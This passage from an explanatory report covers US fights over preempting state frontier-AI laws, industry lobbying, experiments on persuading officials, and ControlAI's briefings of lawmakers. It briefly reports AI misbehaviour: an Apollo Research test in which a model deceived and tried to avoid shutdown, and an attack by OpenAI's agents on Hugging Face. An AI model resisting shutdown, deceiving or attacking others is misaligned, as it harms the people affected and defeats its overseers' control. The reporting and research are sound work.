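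Trump then issued an executive order on 11 December 2025. It directed the attorney general to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and it denied some federal broadband money to states with "onerous" AI laws. A president can't repeal a state law, so Trump could only threaten states with lawsuits and lost funding. On 1 July 2026 the Federal Trade Commission argued in a proposed policy statement that existing federal rules override some state AI laws. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), an advocacy group, replied that the commission has no such power (Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026)).

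Legal threats may work even if the legal theory is weak. Colorado passed a broad law on AI and consumer protection in 2024, and Musk's company xAI and the Justice Department both sued over it. In May 2026, before any court had ruled, Colorado replaced it with a law based on notifying people, which EPIC said removed important safety and testing requirements. But the lawsuits weren't the only pressure. Colorado's legislators had already delayed the original law before Trump signed his order (MultiState, 2025).

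In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan published the Great American AI Act, the long draft they later split up. For three years, it would have overridden state laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models, but not laws on how people use them. Trahan's office said the draft would "federalize" the frontier AI laws in California, New York and Illinois, and state attorneys general could still enforce the federal version, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026).

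This turned many natural allies against the draft. Brad Carson, who leads the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, said it would turn a floor for state legislation into a ceiling. His group ran advertisements in Massachusetts urging Trahan to oppose a ban on state AI laws. On 16 June, 203 state lawmakers from 42 states, including Fiefia, signed a letter against the freeze. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, called the draft the best federal framework for frontier AI safety yet proposed but thought the preemption made it harmful overall.

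The sponsors then narrowed their proposal. The FRONTIER Act, which they introduced in July, would stop states from adding duties in only three areas: risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. Nat Purser, who had worried about the June draft, praised the "narrower preemption" in a statement that Capitol Releases reproduces. These areas still cover most of what HB 286 would have done and most of the existing state laws. On 19 November Trahan went further and proposed making the federal law a minimum, so that states could keep stricter rules.

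The bill may be harder to pass now that advocates have most of what they asked for, because preemption was the main thing Congress could offer the industry in return for accepting regulation. Under a federal minimum, a company still has to follow California's law wherever it is stricter. Obernolte hasn't agreed to the change. Democrats will have 56 seats in the new Senate, according to Lau and colleagues, so they will need at least four Republicans to end a filibuster, and Trump could still veto the bill. If it passes, somebody will have to decide which law is stricter when, for example, one has a shorter reporting deadline and the other has a tougher audit.

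### Are there really fifty sets of rules?

The industry argues for preemption on the grounds that companies can't follow different laws in every state. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) cites a count of 1,134 state AI bills in 2025, of which 131 became law. MultiState tracked 1,102 that year, but only a dozen, in nine states, were about AI safety in the sense of SB 53, while 320 concerned AI-generated content.

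Many of the bills wouldn't regulate anything. Langehennig and Roney (2026), in *Regulate, Promote, or Study*, identified 3,124 AI bills in a collection of about 1.45 million state bills. They used a language model to sort the AI bills by purpose, and people checked its work. About 62% were regulatory, and one in four only ordered studies, task forces or reports. Ordering a study can let legislators appear active without regulating, but it can also lead to a law. After his veto, Newsom asked a group of experts to report on frontier AI, and Wiener based SB 53 partly on their recommendations.

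Three states have laws on frontier AI, and these are similar enough that a company could comply with all of them by following the strictest rule on each point. The argument about conflicting rules is therefore weak for laws on catastrophic risk, but it is stronger for other laws that affect AI. Keith reports that Matt Schruers, who heads the Computer & Communications Industry Association, gave the example of online safety laws that require companies to verify a user's age while limiting the personal data they can collect to do it. Schruers also worries that states will define AI products differently.

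CCIA estimates that preemption would save the federal government about $600 billion by 2035. Of that, $561 billion is extra tax revenue that its economist expects from faster adoption of AI. The estimate depends on CCIA's own assumptions and covers state AI laws in general, so it doesn't measure the cost of three frontier laws. But the industry is right that national security is a strange subject to leave to the states, because the danger crosses state borders and state officials have little access to classified intelligence about it.

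### How much are the two sides spending?

AI companies are spending more on lobbying than ever, and they also fund both sides in elections. The table combines figures from POGO's *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists* (2026), Gold's *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust* (2026), and NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*.

| Who | Purpose | Amount | Source |
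|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia | Federal lobbying, July to September 2026 | About $7.5 million | POGO |
| Meta | Federal lobbying, July to September 2026 | $5.9 million | Gold |
| Leading the Future, which wants light regulation | 2026 midterm elections | At least $54 million | NDTV Profit |
| Public First, which wants stricter regulation | 2026 midterm elections | Over $63 million, by its own count | NDTV Profit |

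The first figure is 61% higher than a year earlier, but it is uncertain because the three companies' own filings add up to only $5.79 million. Infobae's *OpenAI, Anthropic y Nvidia gastaron USD 7,5 millones en lobby en Washington* (2026) attributes the difference to the companies' accounting methods. Neither total shows how much the companies spent opposing safety rules, because they also lobby about chip exports, electricity and child safety, and Anthropic supports some of the rules that others oppose.

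Election money has gone to both sides of the debate over AI regulation, although Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI Action told POGO that "all of the money is on the side of no regulation". Leading the Future's donors include OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and the investor Marc Andreessen. Public First, whose donors include Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, appears to have spent more than its rival. Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026) counts over $180 million in donations from AI companies, executives and investors to political groups connected to the industry.

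Their most expensive contest was a Democratic congressional primary in New York, where Alex Bores, who wrote the state's RAISE Act, ran. Leading the Future spent $8 million against him and Public First spent $15 million for him, according to NDTV Profit. He lost even though Public First spent more. Other legislators may have noticed that sponsoring an AI law can bring millions of dollars of opposition.

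Voters' dislike of AI limits the political influence the industry can buy. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) found that a week before the election, the two networks had put only 5% of their direct spending into contested general-election races. Brockman dropped a planned second donation of $25 million after many OpenAI employees objected. But opponents of regulation need to stop a bill only once, so equal spending by both sides would still favour them.

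### Should governments wait for evidence of harm?

Developers hold much of the evidence Newsom asked for and can decide what to publish. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025), by Stephen Casper, David Krueger and Dylan Hadfield-Menell, argues that a high standard of proof can therefore delay regulation indefinitely. Tobacco companies, for example, spent decades calling for more research into the harm their products did. The paper proposes that the first AI laws should produce evidence, such as by making companies document their models, report incidents and give outsiders access.

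The experts Newsom appointed reached a similar conclusion in 2025, recommending transparency, incident reporting, whistleblower protections and outside assessment. The group included a public opponent of SB 1047, the Stanford computer scientist Fei-Fei Li, who was one of its three leaders.

Waiting for evidence also requires somebody to collect and publish it. In his veto message, Newsom relied partly on the federal AI Safety Institute, which was preparing guidance on national security risks. The institute later became CAISI, and in June 2026 the Trump administration stopped it from publishing its assessments.

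Opponents still have the better argument against expensive restrictions where the evidence is weak. The Cambridge laboratory trial couldn't rule out a large effect, but it found no significant uplift for novices, so it is a poor basis for limiting what every model can discuss. Newsom's caution on hacking was more reasonable when he wrote his message than it would be today, because no model completed AISI's simulated attack until about 18 months later.

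### Would it be better to regulate uses and strengthen defences?

Narayanan and Kapoor want governments to concentrate on how people use AI, as well as on strengthening society's defences. The danger a model poses depends on its use, since the same ability to find software flaws can help a hospital protect itself or help someone attack it. Newsom made a related point when he criticized SB 1047 for applying strict standards to "even the most basic functions" of a large system.

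Rules on how AI is used suit a bank that assesses loans with it, because the bank wants to stay within the law and regulators can inspect the bank. A criminal who uses a model to break into a hospital is already breaking the law, and another rule won't deter them. The developer may be the only company able to notice the attack or make the model refuse. Documentation and incident reports from developers would also help defenders learn what to prepare for.

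But Narayanan and Kapoor's argument gets stronger once a dangerous ability reaches open-weight models, because rules for the original developer then have little effect. Newsom was also right that the amount of computing used in training is a crude measure of danger. A legislature can still both require developers to take precautions and pay for better defences.

### Do safety rules hurt small companies and help China?

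Very few start-ups or universities could reach SB 1047's $100 million threshold, which answered Pelosi's worry about small companies. California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee staff also pointed out that the shutdown requirement covered only models that developers controlled, so people could keep using open models they had downloaded. The large developers already claimed to do much of the risk assessment that the bill required.

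A more plausible concern is that SB 1047 could have hurt small companies and academics indirectly, because many of them build on open-weight models that larger firms give away. A large developer that had to prove it had taken reasonable care might have kept its next model closed, which would have hurt its small users more than the developer itself. Nobody knows how likely this was, because SB 1047 never took effect. SB 53 reduced this risk by dropping the liability.

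Opponents also fear that regulation will let China overtake the United States. This argument is unconvincing for the laws now in force. Writing a safety framework costs very little compared with training a frontier model, and American companies have released several more powerful models since SB 53 took effect in January 2026. China also regulates AI, and requires security assessments for many AI services before the public can use them. Some safety duties even help protect an American lead, since securing model weights makes them harder for a foreign government to steal.

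The argument is much stronger against laws that could stop a model. If a foreign rival were four months behind, a 45-day suspension under the FRONTIER Act would use up more than a third of the lead. The suspension would reduce the lead by less if the rival's government imposed the same limits, but an American statute can't force it to.

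## What do experiments show about persuading policymakers?

Organizations that can't spend millions on elections have to rely on emails, meetings and evidence. Several research teams have tested these methods on real officials by randomly choosing who received a message. If the groups of officials are large enough, a later difference between those who received the message and those who didn't is probably due to the message. Without random selection, researchers might only find that officials who already care about a subject read more about it.

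Some of the trials measured attention, such as whether an office clicked on a link. Others measured belief, such as how well an official expected a programme to work, or action, such as whether a legislator cosponsored a bill. Officials often pay attention to claims without believing them, or believe them without acting, so a message that succeeds at one stage may fail at the next.

### Emails about AI to every state legislature

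Schiff and Schiff (2023), in *Narratives and Expert Information in Agenda-setting*, report an experiment on all of the roughly 7,300 US state legislators. In late 2021, working with a think tank specializing in AI, they sent each office one of six emails, chosen at random. Every email invited the legislator to a webinar on AI that December.

Some emails told a story, such as that of Robert Williams, whom police wrongly arrested because of facial recognition software. Others gave facts from experts and a link to a fact sheet. The control emails only described the think-tank and linked to its website. Each type had one version about economic and technological competition and another about ethics and society.

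The researchers counted clicks on the links, webinar registrations and attendance. Compared with the control emails, stories raised engagement by 34% and expert information by 28%, a difference too small to show that stories work better. The competition and ethics versions also did about equally well, and Schiff and Schiff report the same result in both parties.

These percentages are relative, so their importance depends on how many offices respond to an ordinary email. A 34% rise would add about one response per 100 emails if 3 in 100 offices normally respond, and about ten if 30 in 100 do.

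A click also takes almost no effort, and a staff member may have made it. It doesn't show that the legislator read the material, agreed with it or later voted differently, and an opponent of AI regulation might click to see the other side's arguments. The experiment is good evidence on how to get an office to look at AI policy, but it didn't test whether anyone changed their mind.

Legislatures with more staff and resources engaged more, as did those in states that had not yet passed laws on AI. This is a problem for advocates because the legislators who most need outside information, those in legislatures that meet briefly and have few staff, were less likely to respond when someone offered it.

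These results may be out of date. Schiff and Schiff sent their emails about a year before the release of ChatGPT, when few legislators had heard much about AI. Early American policymaking on AI appeared bipartisan, but *How New Issues Become Polarized* (Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff, 2025) examines how the issue can become partisan. Legislators from the two parties may now respond differently to a message that once interested both.

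*When “Tried and True” Advocacy Strategies Backfire* (Winett, Niederdeppe and colleagues, 2021) measured support instead of clicks, and found that stories could undermine state legislators' support for childcare policies. Childcare is very different from AI, but the result is a reason not to choose a message only because it gets clicks.

### Do officials believe the evidence?

Some of the most detailed evidence on policymakers' beliefs comes from Brazil, where Hjort, Moreira and colleagues (2021) recruited 764 officials from 579 municipalities at conferences for *How Research Affects Policy*. About half were mayors. Each official privately estimated how much a programme for young children would improve learning in their municipality. The researchers then offered them the result of a trial of such a programme in Jamaica, Colombia, Michigan or the United States as a whole.

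Each official received 100 tickets in a lottery for a trip to the United States and could use some of them to buy the result. On average, officials were willing to give up 45 tickets, which the researchers valued at about $36. The researchers set the price at zero for 80% to 90% of participants to avoid learning only about the keenest officials, so almost everyone saw a result.

Officials then gave a new estimate, which on average was close to

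new estimate = 0.68 × old estimate + 0.32 × study result

The estimates used a scale on which an extra year of Brazilian high school is worth 0.2. An official who expected a gain of 0.4, then learned that a study had found 0.1, would typically lower their estimate to about 0.3. Officials took the research seriously, but gave their earlier opinion about twice as much weight as the study's finding.

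Individual officials varied a great deal.

| Response to the study | Share of officials |
|---|---|
| Did not change their estimate | 28% |
| Moved part of the way towards the result | 43% |
| Moved past the result | 13% |
| Moved away from the result | 15% |

Some of this variation comes from rounding, because officials could answer only in steps of 0.1. A small change of mind could therefore look like no change or like an overreaction.

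Officials gave more weight to larger studies, but less than statistics would justify. The Colombian trial had about 11 times as many participants as the Jamaican one. By the researchers' rough calculation, it should have counted about 11 times as heavily relative to an official's earlier opinion, but it counted only 1.8 times as heavily. Advocates who pay for a much bigger study may therefore persuade officials only slightly better than they would with a small one.

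The economists Eva Vivalt and Aidan Coville ran a similar exercise with a hypothetical study at a World Bank workshop. As Hjort and colleagues describe it, the median participant gave equal weight to the study and their earlier opinion, and participants paid too little attention to how precise the result was. They also responded more strongly to good news about a programme than to bad news, which would leave them too optimistic about what works. Hjort and colleagues looked for this bias in Brazil and didn't find it, though their estimate for the larger studies was imprecise. Neither experiment shows how officials respond to bad news about a danger, because both concerned how well a programme works.

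Expert evidence can persuade policymakers even when it challenges their party's position. *Do Policy Makers Listen to Experts?* (Lee, 2021) surveyed state and local policymakers in the United States and showed them established expert findings on three policy debates, some more welcome to Democrats and others to Republicans. Officials moved their beliefs and policy preferences towards the evidence in both cases.

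Lee invited a random sample from a contact list that covered nearly all American local governments with at least 1,000 residents. But the officials who chose to respond may be more open to evidence than those who didn't. Hicks, Bondi and colleagues (2024), in *Reproducing Do Policymakers Listen to Experts?*, reran the analysis with Lee's published code and called it "nearly perfectly replicable". That makes a calculation error unlikely, but it doesn't test whether the result holds for other officials. Good Authority's *Do policymakers listen to evidence or their own biases?* describes a newer experiment in which strong evidence also shifted the attitudes of American local officials.

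These results give some reason for optimism, since politicians seem less stubborn than their public arguments suggest. But answering a survey has no political consequences, so an official who accepts a finding in private may still vote with the party.

### A briefing that changed policy

Hjort and colleagues also measured what officials did, in a 2016 experiment at a conference for newly elected Brazilian mayors. They invited the mayors of 881 municipalities, randomly chosen from 1,818, to a 45-minute session on letters that remind people to pay their taxes. A presenter explained the research, including an estimate that such letters raise payments by 12%, and showed the mayors an example letter to copy.

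Of the invited mayors, 37.9% attended the session. Interviewers who didn't know which mayors had been invited telephoned the municipalities 15 to 24 months later. In the control group, 31.7% of municipalities used some kind of reminder. Attending the session raised the probability of using one by an estimated 10.3 percentage points, or about a third.

The 10.3-point increase is the effect on mayors who attended. Most of those invited did not attend, so each invitation raised the probability by only about 4 points. The 10.3-point estimate is also imprecise, with a standard error of 5.3 points and a plausible range from roughly zero to 21 points.

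The evidence that the session changed beliefs is firmer. More than a year later, officials in municipalities whose mayors had attended gave estimates of the letters' effect that were about 20% closer to the research findings. This was true of tax officials as well as mayors, which suggests that mayors passed the information on to their staff.

Why the session worked is less clear. Some mayors may simply have learned that reminder letters exist, and a recommendation without evidence might have done as well. The session could also have made mayors think more about unpaid taxes in general. The researchers consider this less likely, because the municipalities did not become more likely to offer financial incentives for paying on time.

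### Briefing members of a legislature

Legislators have to win over colleagues, unlike Brazilian mayors, who can introduce reminder letters largely on their own. The political scientist Adam Zelizer tested briefings in an unnamed Southern state legislature, where he worked for a caucus, a group of legislators with a shared interest. He told the Niskanen Center that he met about 75 legislators and prepared briefings on 16 real bills. He randomly varied what information they received, and legislators became more likely to cosponsor a bill after a briefing on it.

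Cosponsoring a bill is better evidence of persuasion than a click, because it publicly commits a legislator to a position. It still isn't a vote, and a bill with many cosponsors can die in committee.

*Legislating while Learning* (Zelizer, 2018) also reports experiments on group discussions and on cues, the signals that legislators take from one another. Legislators don't have time to study every bill, so many follow a colleague who knows the subject. A briefing for that colleague could therefore influence people who didn't attend it. An advocate who persuades only members with little standing on the subject may gain little beyond those members' support.

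Researchers have also tested working with congressional offices over a longer period than a single meeting. Green, Crowley and Scott describe the Research-to-Policy Collaboration in *Proceedings from the 12th Annual Conference on the Science of Dissemination*. Its staff ask congressional offices what evidence they need, prepare researchers to respond quickly, and help the two sides keep working together. The offices therefore choose the questions, whereas Zelizer and the Brazilian presenter chose their subjects beforehand.

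*Shifting the paradigm of research-to-policy impact* reports that the programme's pilot matched researchers with ten congressional offices and produced 79 requests for evidence about children and young people. It also reports that, in a randomized trial in 2019, the full programme increased the use of research evidence in legislation.

Policymakers' use of research is difficult to measure. Long, Green and colleagues, in *Proceedings from the 13th Annual Conference on the Science of Dissemination*, describe two methods: a survey of 80 congressional staff about how they use research, and a system for coding the text of bills. Staff may exaggerate their use of research. The text of a bill is stronger evidence, but a bill can refer to good research and still be badly designed. The researchers who presented the programme also helped evaluate it, so a trial by an outside team would be more convincing.

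The model might suit AI policy, where congressional offices often need a quick technical answer. But the pilot dealt with child and youth policy, which researchers have studied for decades. If an office asked whether AI helps novices make a pathogen, researchers would have to explain why the laboratory trial was inconclusive even though computer-based studies showed a large effect.

### Do warnings of extinction distract from present harms?

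Some critics fear that talk of human extinction draws attention away from harms that AI already causes, such as biased decisions. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested this with 10,800 people in three online experiments. They registered their plans in advance, which makes it harder to pick convenient results afterwards. Participants read news headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic risk, described its immediate effects on society or emphasized its benefits.

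Participants worried much more about immediate harms than about existential ones. Headlines about catastrophe made them more concerned about catastrophic risks but no less concerned about current harms. Gilardi told the University of Zurich that public discussion "shouldn't be 'either-or'".

This is good evidence against the idea that people have a fixed amount of worry to divide between dangers, at least just after they read some headlines. Governments face a tighter limit, because committees can mark up only so many bills and agencies can hire only so many people. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review, notes that the experiments don't show how warnings of extinction affect funding, expertise and regulators' attention. It also cites Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential agendas for governing AI can make documented harms less visible.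 So even if warnings of extinction don't distract the public from other harms, they could still distract governments, as the critics say.

The results also give advocates a practical reason to discuss both immediate harms and extinction. People in the experiments already cared about immediate harms, so a speaker who dismisses those harms to talk about extinction loses common ground with the audience for no apparent benefit.

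*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) describes another experiment, in which each AI expert read one of four passages, chosen at random. Three were warnings: one by the AI researcher Stuart Russell, one by the computer scientist Bill Joy that dealt mainly with technologies other than AI, and a vivid near-future scenario by Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher. The fourth, used as a baseline, was a WIRED article on preventing malicious use of AI that mentioned neither human-level AI nor extinction.

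This design lets researchers compare whole passages, but it can't show what makes one more persuasive. Russell's passage differs from Aschenbrenner's in author, style and argument, and any of these could affect the reader. Schiff and Schiff combined each type of email with each theme, so they could separate the effect of telling a story from the effect of the theme. A similar design could show whether legislators respond more to a vivid scenario, a test result or a famous name.

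### What carries over to an unprecedented catastrophe?

None of these trials asked officials to act against an event that had never happened. The Brazilian mayors heard about a policy that researchers had tested several times, and they could expect it to bring in extra revenue while they were still in office. No experiment can show how many pandemics a DNA-screening law would prevent.

Lee's results also concern established expert findings. Forecasters disagree widely about the risk of human extinction, so an official willing to follow the experts would still have to decide which ones. Nothing in these trials suggests that more precise-sounding estimates would solve that problem, especially since the Brazilian officials paid too little attention to how reliable each study was.

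Advocates have measured evidence about parts of the threat. Researchers have tested whether DNA suppliers catch disguised orders, and AISI has counted how often models complete a simulated attack. These results resemble the evidence that persuaded officials in the trials, and the supplier test also suggests a specific remedy. They would probably persuade more officials than an estimate of extinction risk would, but that would need to be tested.

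A persuaded official may still be unable to do much. Tax reminders are cheap, they arouse little opposition, and a mayor can adopt them alone. A bill to regulate frontier developers has well-funded opponents and usually needs 60 votes in the Senate. Suppose invitations to a briefing raised each senator's chance of supporting the bill by 4 percentage points, the size of the effect in Brazil. That would add four votes on average, probably enough only if about 56 senators already supported the bill.

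Who presents the evidence may matter too. The Brazilian session had the backing of well-known universities and a municipal association that mayors trusted, and Hjort and colleagues caution that officials might respond differently to other sources. A group such as ControlAI, which briefs politicians on extinction risk and campaigns for particular laws, can't assume it would get the same reception.

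Advocacy groups could measure their own effect without refusing anyone a meeting. They could put legislators in a random order, brief the first half, and compare how many in each half had cosponsored a bill before briefing the rest. Congress, with 535 voting members, is too small for a simple trial to reliably detect a rise in cosponsorship from 10% to 14%, which would require about 1,000 legislators in each group. Zelizer partly avoided this problem by using 16 bills, which gave him many decisions to compare for each legislator. The state legislatures together have enough members for a simple trial on a single proposal, as long as sponsors introduce similar bills in many states. In such a trial, researchers could also check whether the offices that click on an email are the ones that later support the bill.

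## How do advocates explain a threat that has not yet occurred?

Most advocates work out what to say by trial and error, without randomized experiments. ControlAI, a non-profit that wants to prevent the development of superintelligence (AI more capable than people at almost everything), has published unusually detailed notes on how it does this. *What We Learned from Briefing 70+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI*, by García Martínez, describes the meetings she held for ControlAI with British parliamentarians between late 2024 and mid-May 2025. Just over a third of the parliamentarians were in the House of Commons and about as many were in the House of Lords. The others sat in the Scottish, Welsh and Northern Irish legislatures.

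### Getting a meeting

At first she looked for members with a known interest in AI. That was slow, and writing to members she had no connection with worked better than she expected. If they didn't answer, she kept writing, because she thought busy offices reply to whatever is at the top of the inbox that day. Nobody got angry, and some thanked her. At the end of each meeting she tried to ask which colleagues might be interested, and sometimes got an introduction.

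ControlAI offered 45 minutes of explanation to parliamentarians who had almost nobody to research the subject for them. A member of the Commons typically has three to five staff, many of them busy with constituents' problems, and some members of the Lords have none. García Martínez estimates that 80% to 85% of the parliamentarians were only somewhat familiar with AI, mostly from using ChatGPT for simple tasks. One staff member told her it was "only good for chicken recipes, and not even very good ones!" It is hard to persuade someone with that experience that the same technology could kill everyone.

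### What ControlAI brought to the meetings

García Martínez found that when she simply told members that AI could cause human extinction, they asked how, and she lacked the standing to convince them. So she began with a one-sentence statement from 2023, which called reducing the risk of extinction from AI a global priority, and gave them the list of signatories. These include the AI scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio and the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Members read down the list, sometimes remarking on a name they knew, such as Bill Gates.

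The list got members to listen, but it didn't explain why the people on it were worried. A member who relies on it has no answer when another well-known scientist disagrees. García Martínez therefore also explained the reasons, using phrases that members could repeat to colleagues, such as "grown, not built" to describe AI. Engineers write ordinary software line by line, but a language model learns from data, and its developers can't fully explain what it has learned.

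She also brought polling that ControlAI had carried out with YouGov, in which 79% of people in Britain wanted an AI regulator and 87% wanted developers to prove their systems safe before release. A politician can learn from such a poll that a position is popular, but not how much voters would give up for it. Press cuttings were another sign of public interest, and members often asked to keep them. One was a *Times* article about a version of ChatGPT that "tried to stop itself from being shut down". It described an experiment by Apollo Research, a British testing group. A member who saw only the headline would not know that the researchers had deliberately created situations in which deception would help a model reach its goal.

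Advocates gave members a familiar standard by comparing AI with other industries. Governments require proof that a bridge, a medicine or an aircraft is safe before the public uses it, and advocates argued that they should require the same for AI. The comparison is a good argument for testing, but it doesn't show what would count as proof. Engineers can calculate the load a bridge must carry, but there is no accepted test for whether a frontier model is safe. García Martínez also warns that comparing AI with drug approval can easily divert the conversation to drugs.

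Some members' objections rested on assumptions that they revealed only when she asked. One thought that a company's board would stop any system that posed an unacceptable risk, because "that is what boards are for!" Others said that governments had failed to control social media and doubted that governments could manage anything more powerful. She used the social media example to argue for acting before a technology spreads.

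### What does a one-in-three success rate show?

About one in three of the lawmakers ControlAI met agreed to support its campaign publicly. The rate later rose to about 48.5%, according to *How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach?* by lgonza and a co-author. By 5 May 2026, 125 parliamentarians had signed ControlAI's statement, 93 of them at Westminster. The numbers come from ControlAI, and both authors disclose that they belong to Torchbearer Community, a group that works with it.

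The 48.5% excludes politicians who signed without a meeting or before it began. ControlAI had held a little over 160 meetings, so even if the rate applied to all of them, it would account for only about 78 of the 125 signatures. This rough calculation suggests that perhaps 47 politicians signed without needing a briefing to persuade them.

Some members who attended a briefing may also have been willing to sign without one. People who set aside 45 minutes to discuss AI are probably more open to the argument than people who ignore the invitation. Suppose 75 members attend and 25 sign, but 15 of the 25 would have signed if ControlAI had just emailed them the text. The success rate is still one in three, although the briefings persuaded only ten people. ControlAI has no comparison group, such as members it randomly chose not to brief, so it can't tell how many of its actual signatories would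 have signed without a briefing.

Growing news coverage of AI also had an influence, and each new signature made signing less risky for the next lawmaker. ControlAI itself attributes lawmakers' support "in part" to thousands of messages from the public, though lgonza credits emails alone with only five to ten signatures.

Signatories also commit to less than they would by signing a warning of extinction. ControlAI's *Campaign Statement* begins by reporting what scientists and company heads have said about extinction, and a signatory can accept that they said it without agreeing with them. It then adds that superintelligent systems "would compromise national and global security" and calls on the government to keep its promise of binding regulation. Labour made that promise in its 2024 manifesto, so Labour members who signed were asking the government to do what their own party had promised.

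To judge whether 125 signatures is a lot, lgonza compares ControlAI with eight other British campaigns. The table shows three of them, and its last two columns are calculated from the other figures.

| Campaign | Signatures | Time | Staff working on Parliament | Signatures per year | Per staff member per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ControlAI | 125 | 16 months | About 3 | 94 | 31 |
| People's Pledge, for a referendum on the EU | 87 | About 12 months | 3 to 5 | 87 | 17 to 29 |
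| Zero Hour, for a climate and nature bill | 246 | About 5.5 years | 1 to 2 | 45 | 22 to 45 |
| The Big Ask, for a climate change law | 412 | 3.5 years | 10 to 20 | 118 | 6 to 12 |

ControlAI did well for a small group with no contacts in Parliament and an unfamiliar subject. But Zero Hour may have been just as efficient, depending on how many staff it had. The campaigns also asked for different things. Members who supported the Big Ask added their names to a parliamentary motion, which is a small commitment. But that campaign also mobilized about 200,000 people to write to their representatives, and it ended with the Climate Change Act of 2008.

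The later actions of ControlAI's supporters are better evidence of commitment than their signatures. The House of Lords held two debates on superintelligence in January 2026. In March, Alex Sobel, a Labour MP who supports the campaign, proposed amending a cybersecurity bill to let ministers order the shutdown of data centres or AI systems in an emergency. Eleven members from three parties co-sponsored the amendment. In September he introduced a bill, drafted by ControlAI, to ban developing superintelligence in Britain. But Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on 'superintelligent' AI* notes that bills from individual members very rarely become law, because they get little time and usually lack government support.

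### Taking the campaign to Congress

ControlAI began briefing American politicians in mid-2025. In about the first nine months, the equivalent of 1.2 full-time employees met with 18 members of Congress and with aides at more than 90 congressional offices, according to lgonza. Most of the contact was therefore with aides, who decide much of what reaches a member but can't sponsor a bill.

ControlAI says it has given over 100 briefings to members of Congress and their staff, and helped citizens send 195,000 messages to elected officials. These numbers measure effort, and ControlAI does not publish an American equivalent of its British success rate. Its American request is also more demanding, since it wants Congress to support a worldwide ban on superintelligence. Sanders and Casar have proposed a ban of this kind, but there is no public evidence that the briefings led to their proposal.

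### What can other methods convey?

An *open letter* can quickly show that many experts share a concern. The 2023 statement on extinction risk proposed no policy, so people who disagreed about policy could easily sign it. Another letter that spring called on laboratories to stop training more powerful models for six months. It gathered more than 30,000 signatures, but no major laboratory stopped. The extinction statement had no immediate legal effect either, but two years later it was ControlAI's best opening argument.

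Testimony puts a claim on the public record and lets legislators question the person making it. In 2023, Stuart Russell explained to a Senate subcommittee how language models work. In his *Written Testimony*, he discussed present harms such as bias alongside the risk of extinction, and proposed removing systems from the market if they violated basic safety requirements. Three years later, Congress has not passed a law requiring this.

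A spoken statement leaves less room for explanation, so a listener can easily misremember what a number refers to. In *Senate Testimony Sept 2026*, Kokotajlo (2026), a former OpenAI researcher, told senators there was an "about 50%" chance that AI companies would automate the whole process of AI research by the end of 2028. A senator who repeats "50%" without that explanation makes it sound like the chance of a disaster.

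Insiders can describe what happens in companies that outsiders can't inspect. Jacob Coxon left Anthropic on 8 September 2026 and accused it and OpenAI, his former employer, of "gambling with our lives". In Hindustan Times' *Congress Is Suddenly Waking Up to the AI Doomsday Threat*, a policy adviser called this "obviously a wake-up call" for politicians who had never heard from a researcher before. Sanders invited colleagues to a private briefing the following week with Hinton, the physicist Max Tegmark and Ajeya Cotra, who had investigated an attack by OpenAI's agents on the company Hugging Face (Stan, 2026, *Bernie Sanders convenes a private Senate briefing on AI dangers*). That attack had happened in July, so nobody can separate its effect from that of Coxon's warning.

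*Live demonstrations* are harder to dismiss than descriptions. In April 2026, researchers showed House members how models without safeguards responded to requests for help with attacks, according to Aesop Academy (2026). Such a demonstration proves that a model will answer, but not that the answer would help an attacker. An advocate who shows a model giving biological advice should therefore mention that the novices in the Cambridge laboratory trial got no significant benefit.

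In a *tabletop exercise*, officials play themselves or their superiors and respond as the organizers reveal a crisis step by step. The players discover practical problems, for example that nobody knows who could order a developer to shut down a model. The best-known American example, Dark Winter, simulated a smallpox attack in June 2001, with former senator Sam Nunn playing the president. The players soon ran short of vaccine. The government ordered enough for every American later that year, but only after the September 11 attacks and the anthrax letters, so the exercise may have made little difference. Players may also later remember the organizers' assumptions as facts, because they experienced them as events. Dark Winter assumed that each patient would infect about ten others, which some epidemiologists later considered too high.

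Advocates have used film to depict the threat, but critics can dispute an imagined scenario. *Slaughterbots*, a short film Stuart Russell made with the Future of Life Institute in 2017, shows swarms of tiny drones recognizing people's faces and killing them. It explained in a few minutes what "autonomous weapon" could mean. Campaigners showed it to diplomats at the Geneva arms talks that November, and millions of people watched it online. The defence analyst Paul Scharre objected that it ignored the countermeasures governments would take, and Russell and his colleagues published a reply. As of 2026, the Geneva talks had not produced a treaty.

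Messages from constituents show politicians that voters care. According to *ControlAI 2025 Impact Report* (Andrea, 2026), over 30,000 people had used ControlAI's tools to send more than 160,000 messages to British and American lawmakers, or about five per person. lgonza estimates that the British emails won one signature for every 1,000 to 2,000 sent. That is a low yield per email, but software makes sending one almost effortless. The bigger problem may be that offices learn to ignore identical letters.

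Fellowships address the shortage of staff that García Martínez noticed. The American Association for the Advancement of Science has placed scientists in congressional offices since 1973, usually for a year, and newer programmes such as TechCongress and the Horizon fellowship specialize in technology. A fellow can explain a bill when a member has to decide on it, whereas an advocate may get one meeting. But fellows' influence is hard to measure, because their job is to serve the member who supervises them.

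### Extinction, national security or present harm?

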